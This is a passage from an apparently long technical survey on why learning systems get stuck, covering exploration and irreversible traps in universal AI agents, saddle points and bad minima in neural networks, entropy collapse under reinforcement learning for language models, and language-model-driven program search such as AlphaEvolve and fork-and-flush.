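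*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions, notes that guarantees of optimality are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) nevertheless proved one for AIQI, an agent that has no model of the world and doesn't plan. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random.

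For any tolerance ε, AIQI can be set up so that V\* − V eventually stays within ε. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof allows it to explore on at most one step in 10,000. The guarantee assumes that AIQI's set of candidate predictors includes the correct one for the rewards its own policy will produce. Kim and Lee also used their method to fix an earlier proof about Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

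### When exploration is fatal

All these guarantees measure performance from the agent's current state. An *irreversible trap* is a state that an agent cannot leave and in which good outcomes are impossible. Once an agent is in one, no policy could do better, so V\* − V is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and considered it probably unavoidable for learning agents in such worlds.

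*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, because the agent would have to take the bad action to learn that it was a fatal mistake.

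Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotic optimality makes matters worse. Their theorem assumes that the true world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that meets the strong standard in all computable worlds will then, with probability 1, either cause any given event or permanently lose the ability to cause it. The event that matters here is the agent's own destruction. The proof has two parts:

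1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but would give maximal rewards forever after one more try. The agent has to become optimal in that world too, so it can never stop trying.
2. Suppose opportunities for self-destruction keep recurring, and some course of action succeeds with a probability of at least 1 per cent each time. The chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

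The agent can avoid destruction only if its opportunities to destroy itself disappear. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that meet only the weak standard. AIQI faces the same danger, although its guarantee allows some error. Its random exploration never fades, so at every step it has a fixed chance of taking any given short sequence of actions, and it will eventually take a fatal one if it keeps getting the opportunity.

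Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something. By the standard of asymptotic optimality, he should have jumped. They therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when its prior and experience suggest that the risk isn't worth taking.

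### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. At each step it hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of handing over control tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

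Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, some with rewards and some with traps that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Exact expectimax required too much computation, so all the learning agents used a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than three exploring agents (Inq, a Thompson sampling agent and one other), because they kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

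Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still destroy itself if its model wrongly rates a fatal action as best. Its guarantee also compares it with the mentor from whatever situation Mentee has reached, so Mentee could fall into a trap without violating the guarantee.

Plaut and colleagues compare the total reward that the agent and the mentor would earn from the same starting state, so the comparison counts everything an agent loses by falling into a trap. They proved that an agent's average loss per step can tend to zero while it asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only worlds with finitely many states, where an agent could eventually ask about each one. The new agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has met before. This relies on the assumption that the right action in one state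 is usually right in similar states.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of values needed to describe a state grows. With n values, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). At that rate, reducing the average loss tenfold would take 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10.

### A better prior or a protected start

Another response is to look for a better prior. Under a good prior, expectimax already weighs what the agent could learn against what it could lose, so forcing it to explore more would only add danger. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and the one experiment that could tell them apart would destroy the world if the first were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, which a fixed rate of exploration doesn't take into account. But nobody has specified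 a prior known to give sensible answers to such questions, and a universal prior isn't guaranteed to give them.

A protected learning phase would instead let the agent make its early mistakes where they do little harm. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck, and by the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown risks to avoid.

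Such a phase would quickly correct the dogmatic prior described above. In the punishing world, any departure from π leads to a reward of 0 forever. If trainers force the agent to depart once and it then receives a nonzero reward, the probability of that world falls to zero. But training would not help if the prior were changed slightly, so that the punishing world punished only departures after the training period. Everything the agent sees during training would then be equally probable in both parts of the mixture, so the agent would be as dogmatic after training as before.

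## Do neural networks get stuck in local optima during training?

Large neural networks rarely seem to get stuck at bad local minima, although small ones often do. Reinforcement learning has a further problem because its data depend on the current policy, so an agent that stops trying an action stops getting information about it.

A neural network computes its output from adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them to reach a low loss. Gradient descent does this by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. In hill-climbing terms, the neighbourhood of the current weights is a tiny region around them.

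Computing the gradient over all the training data is slow, so most people use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates it from a few random examples at each step. Adam is a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

### Local minima and saddle points

Gradient descent comes to rest only at *critical points*, where the slope is zero in every direction. Some are local minima, and others are *saddle points*, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

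*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses the function 5x² − y² as an example. It has a saddle at (0, 0), where it curves up along x and down along y. If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001 with a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.02. After 50 steps the loss has fallen from 5 to about 0.0001 and has almost stopped changing, so the search appears to have found a minimum. But y is still growing, and after about 350 steps it reaches 1, where the loss is about −1 and falling quickly.

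If the downward curve is a hundred times weaker, as in 5x² − 0.01y², the same escape takes about 34,500 steps. Someone watching only the loss could easily mistake such a saddle for a local minimum.

### Why saddles outnumber minima

Researchers long thought, with some reason, that bad local minima were the main obstacle to training neural networks. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) cites work from 1996 which showed that even a single neuron can have many bad minima on a suitably chosen dataset. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer and purely linear neurons has saddles but no bad minima, though such a network can only compute linear functions.

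Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddles are a greater difficulty than local minima when there are many weights. At a critical point of a function with N variables, the surface has a curvature along each of N perpendicular directions, given by the eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. At a local minimum, none of these curvatures is negative. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the probability that all of them were positive would be 2⁻ᴺ, which is 1 in 4 for two variables, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and less than 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

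On random surfaces the curvatures are not independent of each other, and they depend on the loss. In 2007 the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean worked out how they vary with the loss for one class of random functions. At critical points with a high loss, many of the curvatures are negative. At lower losses the whole distribution shifts upwards, until at the global minimum all of them are positive. A local minimum with a loss far above the global one therefore becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows.

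Dauphin and colleagues checked whether the pattern also holds for neural networks, whose loss is not a random function. They trained small networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and looked for critical points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. The higher the loss at a critical point, the larger the share of directions that led down. Many curvatures were close to zero, which suggests plateaus. The exact distribution of curvatures did not match the theory, and the networks had only one hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about much larger networks.

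Some saddles in neural networks come from symmetry. If two hidden neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network effectively has one fewer neuron. If their weights differ slightly, the difference has to grow before the neurons can take on separate roles, and the loss may barely change meanwhile.

### Small networks that do get stuck

Safran and Shamir showed that bad minima exist even in a simple setting. One network, the teacher, produces the correct answers, and a second, the student, learns to reproduce them. Each network adds up the outputs of a layer of *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A student with as many neurons as the teacher can match it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is 0.

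They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes, and used a computer-assisted proof to check that its stopping points were close to real local minima. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a bad local minimum.

| Neurons in teacher | Student the same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
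| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

The share of runs that got stuck rose from 0.3 per cent with six neurons to 94 per cent with twenty. So the argument that local minima become rare in high dimensions fails for these networks, at least over this range of sizes. The networks have a lot of structure that a random surface lacks.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) reports that in each bad minimum, one or more student neurons point roughly away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the other neurons have adjusted to offset the error. Turning a wrong neuron round would raise the loss unless the others changed too. The same kind of interaction creates peaks in the NK model.

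In the paper's simulations with a 17-neuron teacher, 13 per cent of starts reached the global minimum with 17 student neurons, 59 per cent with 18, and 99.6 per cent with 19. But in the paper's separate comparison of optimisers, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons reached it in only 77.5 per cent of starts, so the size of the improvement from 18 to 19 neurons is uncertain.

An extra neuron helps because it adds directions in which the search can move, much as flipping more bits at once gives the three-bit search more moves. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several families of bad minima into saddles. But Huang and colleagues found that one extra neuron removed only the minima with a single wrong neuron. Minima with two or more wrong neurons could survive, and some of these had no counterpart in the smaller network.

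### Wide networks and dead neurons

Most networks in practical use have far more neurons than these students. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent almost always reaches zero training loss if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough. Each weight in a very wide network has to change only slightly to fit the data. Over such small changes the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the squared error is almost convex and gradient descent meets no bad minima along its path. However, the width their proof requires grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for a thousand examples.

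Arnulf Jentzen and several co-authors have since proved results that seem to say the opposite. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, show that SGD, Adam and other standard optimisers miss the global minimum with a probability that tends to 1 as ReLU networks grow. Their argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is negative for every possible input always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights make no difference to the loss, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it.
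2. Random starting weights give each neuron in the first layer some chance of being dead in this way. In a wide enough layer, at least three almost certainly are.
3. A network with three dead neurons is in effect a smaller network. If the full network can't fit the data exactly, the smaller one has a strictly higher minimum loss.

If each neuron has a 1 per cent chance of being dead, a layer of 100 neurons has about an 8 per cent chance of containing at least three dead ones, and a layer of 1,000 has a 99.7 per cent chance.

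This doesn't contradict the proof of Du and his colleagues, because the third step assumes that some error is unavoidable. With enough neurons, a network can fit any fixed set of distinct examples exactly, so the assumption requires the dataset to grow with the network. Losing ten neurons out of a thousand may also raise the lowest attainable loss by very little. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen say that their theorem doesn't mean training fails, only that its success must come from reaching a loss close to the minimum. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert, 2022) had already proved a result of this kind in one setting, where the expected final loss is at most a constant divided by a power of the width, so it approaches zero as the network gets wider.

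In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) extend the result from the training data to the average loss over all data the network might be given. For fully connected networks in general, they prove only that the probability of missing the optimum is above zero, which they call a "rather weak" conclusion. For very deep and narrow networks, this probability tends to 1.

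A single dead layer can make a deep network fail, because no information about the input gets past it. In a network with two ReLU neurons per layer, every layer after the first receives only zero or positive inputs. A neuron in these layers is certain to be dead, meaning it always outputs zero, if both its weights and its constant term start out negative, which has a probability of 1/8. Both neurons in a layer are therefore dead with a probability of at least 1/64. Over 100 such layers, the chance that at least one is completely dead is about 79 per cent, and the network then gives the same output for every input, however long it is trained. This example is unrealistic, because practical layers are much wider and most deep networks have connections that carry signals past each layer.

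### Does missing the global minimum matter?

Training may not have reached a minimum even when it appears to have stopped at one. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on several regression tasks and found that many runs ended in long, nearly flat channels. Along a channel, two neurons become increasingly similar while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. Their combined output approximates a derivative because it is the difference between two almost equal functions, multiplied by a very large number. The pair can therefore compute something that neither neuron could alone, and the loss keeps falling extremely slowly.

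These channels look like ordinary flat minima unless you inspect them carefully. The losses reached in them were similar to those at true local minima, so ending up in a channel seemed no worse. That comparison doesn't show how far either was from the global minimum.

A network that can fit its training data exactly can usually do so in many ways, all of which are global minima of the training loss. These solutions may behave differently on new data. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimiser affects which kind of solution training finds, as well as how fast it gets there. They want researchers to design optimisers that find solutions with desired properties. On this view, the starting point and the route matter even when the search ends at a global minimum, because solutions with the same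 training loss can differ in ways people care about.

### Hard problems without bad minima

Removing every bad minimum would not make training easy. The standard example is *parity*, where the network must report whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of the input bits is odd. For random inputs, the parity of any wrong subset matches the right answer exactly half the time, so a guess that is wrong by only one bit scores no better than any other wrong guess. With 20 input bits, there are more than a million possible subsets. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that no method that learns only from averages over the data can learn parities efficiently, and full-batch gradient descent is such a method.

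In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied *tree tensor networks*, which can compute parities but are simple enough to analyse. Each node in such a network combines the outputs of the nodes below it through a function that is linear in each input separately, such as multiplication. They proved that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum is global, provided its weights are as small as they can be without changing the function. From any point that isn't optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

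Even so, gradient descent can't learn all parities in polynomial time in these networks. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles are responsible. For a parity of n bits, they found a saddle at a half-learned solution, where moving a distance d lowers the loss by at most roughly d^(n/2). With 20 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by at most roughly 10⁻¹⁰. They proved that the saddle exists, but not that it accounts for the whole difficulty.

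This result rules out one popular explanation of why training usually works. At least in this model, the absence of bad minima can't explain why networks learn some tasks and not others, since parity has no bad minima either and networks still fail to learn it. As with the exponentially long climbs on single-peaked landscapes, success depends on whether the slope gives useful guidance along the way.

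### When the policy chooses the data

In ordinary training, the data stay the same whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from their rewards, so a change in its policy changes what it observes next.

*Policy gradient* methods apply hill climbing to the policy itself. In the simplest case the agent makes a single choice, and each action a has an adjustable score θₐ. The *softmax* rule turns the scores into probabilities, π(a) = exp(θₐ)/Σ exp(θ_b), where the sum runs over all actions b. If r(a) is the reward for action a and J is the policy's average reward, the slope of J with respect to θₐ is

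π(a) × (r(a) − J).

The second factor is positive for any action that is better than average, so gradient ascent always raises the score of the best action. There is no local optimum, since softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. But the first factor makes the slope tiny for an action that the policy rarely takes. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the step size is 1. The probability of the better action takes about 55 steps to reach 50 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent, and about 5,000 steps if it starts at 0.01 per cent.

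Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that softmax policy gradients also converge to the best policy in Markov decision processes if each pair of state and action has its own score, the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and the agent has some chance of starting in every state.

That last condition matters because an agent can't improve its choices in states it never reaches. In the earlier example, the agent either stops for a reward of 1 or continues to a choice between left (0) and right (10). Suppose its policy continues half the time and then goes right 5 per cent of the time. Continuing is worth 0.5, so the gradient favours stopping. Meanwhile the probability of going right increases, but more and more slowly, because the agent reaches the second state less often. Continuing becomes the better choice only when that probability exceeds 10 per cent. Policy iteration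 avoids this delay because it checks every state in each round.

In longer problems such delays can multiply. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed decision processes where the number of steps is at least

(1/η) × |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ))),

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor and c is a positive constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. If c were 0.2, for example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would need |S|⁴ steps, and one with a discount factor of 0.95 would need |S|¹⁶. With 100 states, this is the difference between 10⁸ and 10³². The result holds even with exact gradients and a good spread of starting states, so better exploration of the states would not remove it. It is a worst case, and Li and colleagues suggest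 that modified updates or a suitable penalty term could speed up convergence.

Real agents have to estimate gradients from the actions they have taken, which makes rare actions even harder to learn about. If the better action has a probability of 0.01 per cent, an agent that samples 1,000 actions has about a 90 per cent chance of never trying it. If the agent never tries it, the estimated gradient contains no information about that action's reward, however large the reward is.

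A common remedy is to reward the policy for its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), so a policy that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that takes a single action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time has about 0.24 bits. The bonus keeps probabilities away from zero, but the agent loses some reward by taking actions it already knows to be worse.

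### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model is a policy that chooses one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, which produces the *base model*, and then often apply *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks each result, and training raises the probability of the successful attempts relative to the others.

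Reinforcement learning methods that compare attempts with one another get no reward signal from a problem if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.16 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of 16. Reinforcement learning can therefore easily make a fairly likely solution more likely, but it may take a very long time to strengthen a rare one.

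Training also tends to reduce the model's entropy, because each success shifts probability towards approaches that already work. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues found that performance R and entropy H roughly followed R = −a·exp(H) + b, with constants a and b fitted to each model and task. By this formula, performance improves only as entropy falls, and reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. They proposed restricting updates on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

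Low entropy does no harm if the model's remaining approach is the best one, but the model is stuck if that approach works on only most problems and it no longer produces the alternatives that would solve the rest. The model is then in much the same position as the Bayesian agent that stopped trying an uncertain action, except that the agent estimated the value of trying again and the model did not.

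### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tests whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not. Both models got k attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. With k = 1, this measures how reliable a model is, while a large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

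An invented example with two problems shows how the ranking can change with k. The base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts but the second in 0.01 per cent.

| Attempts allowed | Average share solved by base model | Average share solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
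| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models did better with many. The range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already produce it. Six popular RLVR algorithms gave similar results, and all fell well short of training models to reliably solve every problem the base model could solve with many attempts.

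*Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new reasoning patterns. This fits the missing-data explanation, because the teacher supplies successful attempts that the student would hardly ever have produced, much as a mentor showed Mentee parts of the grid that it had not explored.

One objection is that a base model's success at large k may be partly due to lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. The comparison of reasoning partly addresses this objection because it covers more than final answers. Guessing is also much less useful in programming, where the code has to pass tests.

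A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle the base model could already produce every solution. If it would find a solution once in a billion attempts and the trained model finds it half the time, most people would say that training had added an ability. The claim that training only brings out existing abilities is more informative when the base model succeeds within a practical number of attempts.

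Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They used a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from a reference model, and periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model being trained. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from particular training methods rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

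*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if the problems come in a suitable order. To see why order could matter, suppose a solution needs four steps, and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so it gets almost no training signal. If trainers supply the first three steps, it succeeds once in ten attempts and can learn the fourth. Once it gets the fourth step right 90 per cent of the time, they supply only the first two, and it succeeds in 9 per cent of attempts. If each further step improves in the same way, the success rate is still about 7 per cent when the model first attempts the whole problem without help.

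As of 2026 the two sides have not settled the matter, but their findings are largely compatible. Yue and colleagues tested the methods common in early 2025, which mostly strengthened solutions the model already produced fairly often. Longer training and curricula change which solutions the model encounters. They need more computation, or someone who can divide a hard problem into steps. A curriculum of the kind just described doesn't help when nobody knows the intermediate steps.

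## Do AI systems that search for programs and research ideas get stuck?

A language model with fixed weights can also propose the candidates that a search tries. These searches do get stuck. Their scores tend to level off, and separate runs of the same system can level off at very different scores. The simplest versions still do well on many tasks, and clearing the model's memory of its earlier reasoning can help a stalled run start improving again.

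### The keep-if-better loop

Most of these systems build on the same loop:

1. Show a language model a program, a description of the task and the results of earlier attempts.
2. Ask the model for a change to the program.
3. Run the changed program and score it with an automatic test.
4. Keep the change if the score is the best so far, and otherwise undo it. Then go back to step 1.

A well-known example is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it as an agent that changes the code that trains a model, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the chosen measure improves. According to Fortune (2026), some critics said Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, a kind of automated experimentation AI companies had used for years. The loop can still be useful. Willison (2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias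 Lütke, ran a variant of it on the company's template software. It found dozens of small optimisations, and the software became 53 per cent faster at its main job.

This loop is first-improvement hill climbing, which tries one neighbour at a time and accepts it if it scores higher. The neighbourhood is the set of programs the model is likely to write next. It has no sharp boundary, but a run of 100 steps will almost certainly miss a change the model proposes only once in 10,000 attempts.

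This neighbourhood is still much wider than that of random mutation. A program that picked 20 characters at random from an alphabet of 100 would produce a particular 20-character edit once in 10⁴⁰ tries on average. A language model can write it on the first try if the edit uses a familiar technique.

The model can also edit several parts of a program at once. Suppose a training program needs a new setting. One edit must define the setting and another must use it. On its own, the first edit has no effect and the second crashes the program, so a search that made one edit at a time and accepted only improvements would reject both. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt with instructions to make such edits together.

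### How AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population

AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs instead of only the best one. At each step, it picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration, and shows a language model these programs and their scores. The model writes its changes as find-and-replace edits. AlphaEvolve then tests the new program and adds it to the database if it is promising.

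Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this setting was 49, from a method published in 1969. AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

The database combines two older ideas, *MAP-Elites* and *islands*. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out, the AlphaEvolve paper gives few details of how the database combines them, but OpenEvolve is an open-source system based on the same design.

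MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar database, with a grid based on the length of the code and how much it differs from the rest of the population. A new program enters the database if its cell is empty or if it beats the program already there.

For example, suppose the best program so far is short and scores 0.80, and the model writes a long, unusual one that scores 0.60. A keep-if-better loop would discard it. MAP-Elites keeps it if no other program occupies its cell, so the model may later improve it to 0.70 and then 0.85. Like novelty search, MAP-Elites can keep a candidate because it is different, but only if it scores highest in its cell.

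Islands are separate populations, each with its own grid. A new program stays on its parent's island, but the best programs occasionally spread to neighbouring islands too. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives typical settings for a related system, which keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and picks an island's best program as the next parent 70 per cent of the time. Without any exchange, the islands would amount to five independent runs, but constant exchange could let one early success take over all five.

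Code length and edit distance are crude measures of variety. Two programs that use the same idea can land in different cells because one has more lines, and programs that use quite different ideas can compete for the same cell.

#### What happens without the population?

Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that always showed the model the original program. It did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. But this change removed both the variety of programs and the ability to build on earlier improvements. The published changes to the matrix program took 15 successive mutations, so restarting from the original each time would probably have hurt performance even if variety had no value.

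*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two forms of MAP-Elites with a simpler rule that capped the population's size and admitted any program that beat its worst member. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. Since the simpler rule also kept many programs, this suggests that a large population is not enough if its members can all be alike.

### Does the search rule or the quality of the proposals limit results?

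*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy, tree and evolutionary search on 22 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate predictive models. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. The main measure was how often an agent's final program would have won a medal.

They divided an agent into two parts. The search rule determines which existing program to work on next, and the *operators* are the prompts that get the language model to draft, debug, improve or combine programs.

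AIDE, a leading agent at the time of the experiments, searches greedily. After a few initial drafts, it keeps improving its highest-scoring program. With the language model DeepSeek R1, it won medals in 39.8 per cent of attempts. Replacing its greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search made little difference, whatever the exploration constant, and evolutionary search didn't help either.

Toledo and colleagues then wrote better operators. They prompt the model for simple ideas first, and for more complex ones once a program has several descendants. When the model improves a program, its prompt includes only earlier attempts to improve that same program, which encourages it to try something different. When it debugs, the prompt includes the whole history of attempted fixes, so that it doesn't keep making and undoing the same change. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning.

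With these operators, greedy search won medals in 45.5 per cent of attempts, and tree search in 47 per cent. The better operators therefore added 5.7 percentage points, and tree search added another 1.5. In hill-climbing terms, AIDE's neighbourhood, the set of solutions its operators could reach in one step, limited it more than its rule for choosing among them.

Exploration may still be important, because some of the new operators were designed to produce more varied ideas. Choosing the starting program more cleverly can't help much if the model writes similar changes whichever program it starts from.

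#### When a greedy agent is enough

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also found that a simple search rule can compete with a complex one. It compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting its training data. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and did three runs of 100 experiments on each task.

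They measured improvement as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. Autoresearch, which keeps only the best version, averaged 0.192, while the leading agent, a four-stage tree search, averaged 0.193. An agent based on Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had done best for Toledo and colleagues, came last. The two studies used different tasks, models and budgets, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

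Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes to the code often helped, and stalled where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts out greedy and explores several branches once it stops making progress. It outperformed all six other agents. Zou and colleagues treat this as preliminary support for their explanation, since they designed the agent after studying the earlier results.

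Zou and colleagues found no significant link between an agent's final performance and the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried. The first version of their benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), had found that agents that explored more widely did better across eight tasks. The newer study suggests that variety may not be enough if the solutions all stay close to the starting program. OpenEvolve's did, even though it tried the most kinds of solution for its number of steps. The two leading agents moved further away and concentrated on fewer directions.

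### Do runs level off and ideas become alike?

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agent eight times from the same starting point on a programming-contest problem. The runs levelled off at scores ranging from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computation. Comparing the runs shows that the lower-scoring ones had stopped short of what the same agent could achieve. A flat score in a single run would not show this, because the run might have found the best possible solution.

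To see whether each run kept returning to the same ideas, the researchers had a language model summarise what each submitted program did, so that coding style would matter less. The model then judged which of two programs was more like a third. The researchers used many of these judgments to draw maps that placed similar programs close together. Across five tasks, the maps predicted 85 per cent of the judgments that had not been used to draw them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

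Programs from the same run mostly stayed in one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an *idea basin*. This term is looser than "basin of attraction" because the runs might have been able to leave.

Some loops do more than make small adjustments. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a change only if it improves the result, yet still revised its view of what was limiting a model. The agent concluded that adding ordinary capacity no longer helped and tried a lightweight form of memory instead. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* argues, less optimistically, that such loops tend to end up only refining their current best version unless something outside the loop gives them direction.

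#### Restarting the conversation but keeping the work

Cai and colleagues tested a method for getting out of idea basins, which they call fork-and-flush:

1. Start four agents from nothing and give each about 6 per cent of the total budget. Keep the one with the best score.
2. Let that agent continue alone until the run has used 33 per cent of the budget.
3. Make four copies of its files. Give each copy to an agent with an empty chat history and another 6 per cent of the budget, and again keep the best.
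4. Let the winner continue, and repeat step 3 when the run has used 66 per cent of the budget.

They compared this with one long run and with four independent runs of a quarter the length, counting only the best result of the four. All three methods had the same total budget. In a separate test on 11 of the 13 tasks, they tried forking alone and flushing alone. The scores below are averages on a scale that compares the methods with one another, so a score of 1 doesn't mean a perfect solution.

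| Method | All 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | not reported |
| Clearing the chat history only | not reported | 0.55 |
| Forking only | not reported | 0.57 |
| Forking and clearing the history | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average score on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking problem, where one long run averaged 155.3 points and fork-and-flush averaged 144.6. With about five runs per task, the result for any single task is uncertain, but the overall advantage is large.

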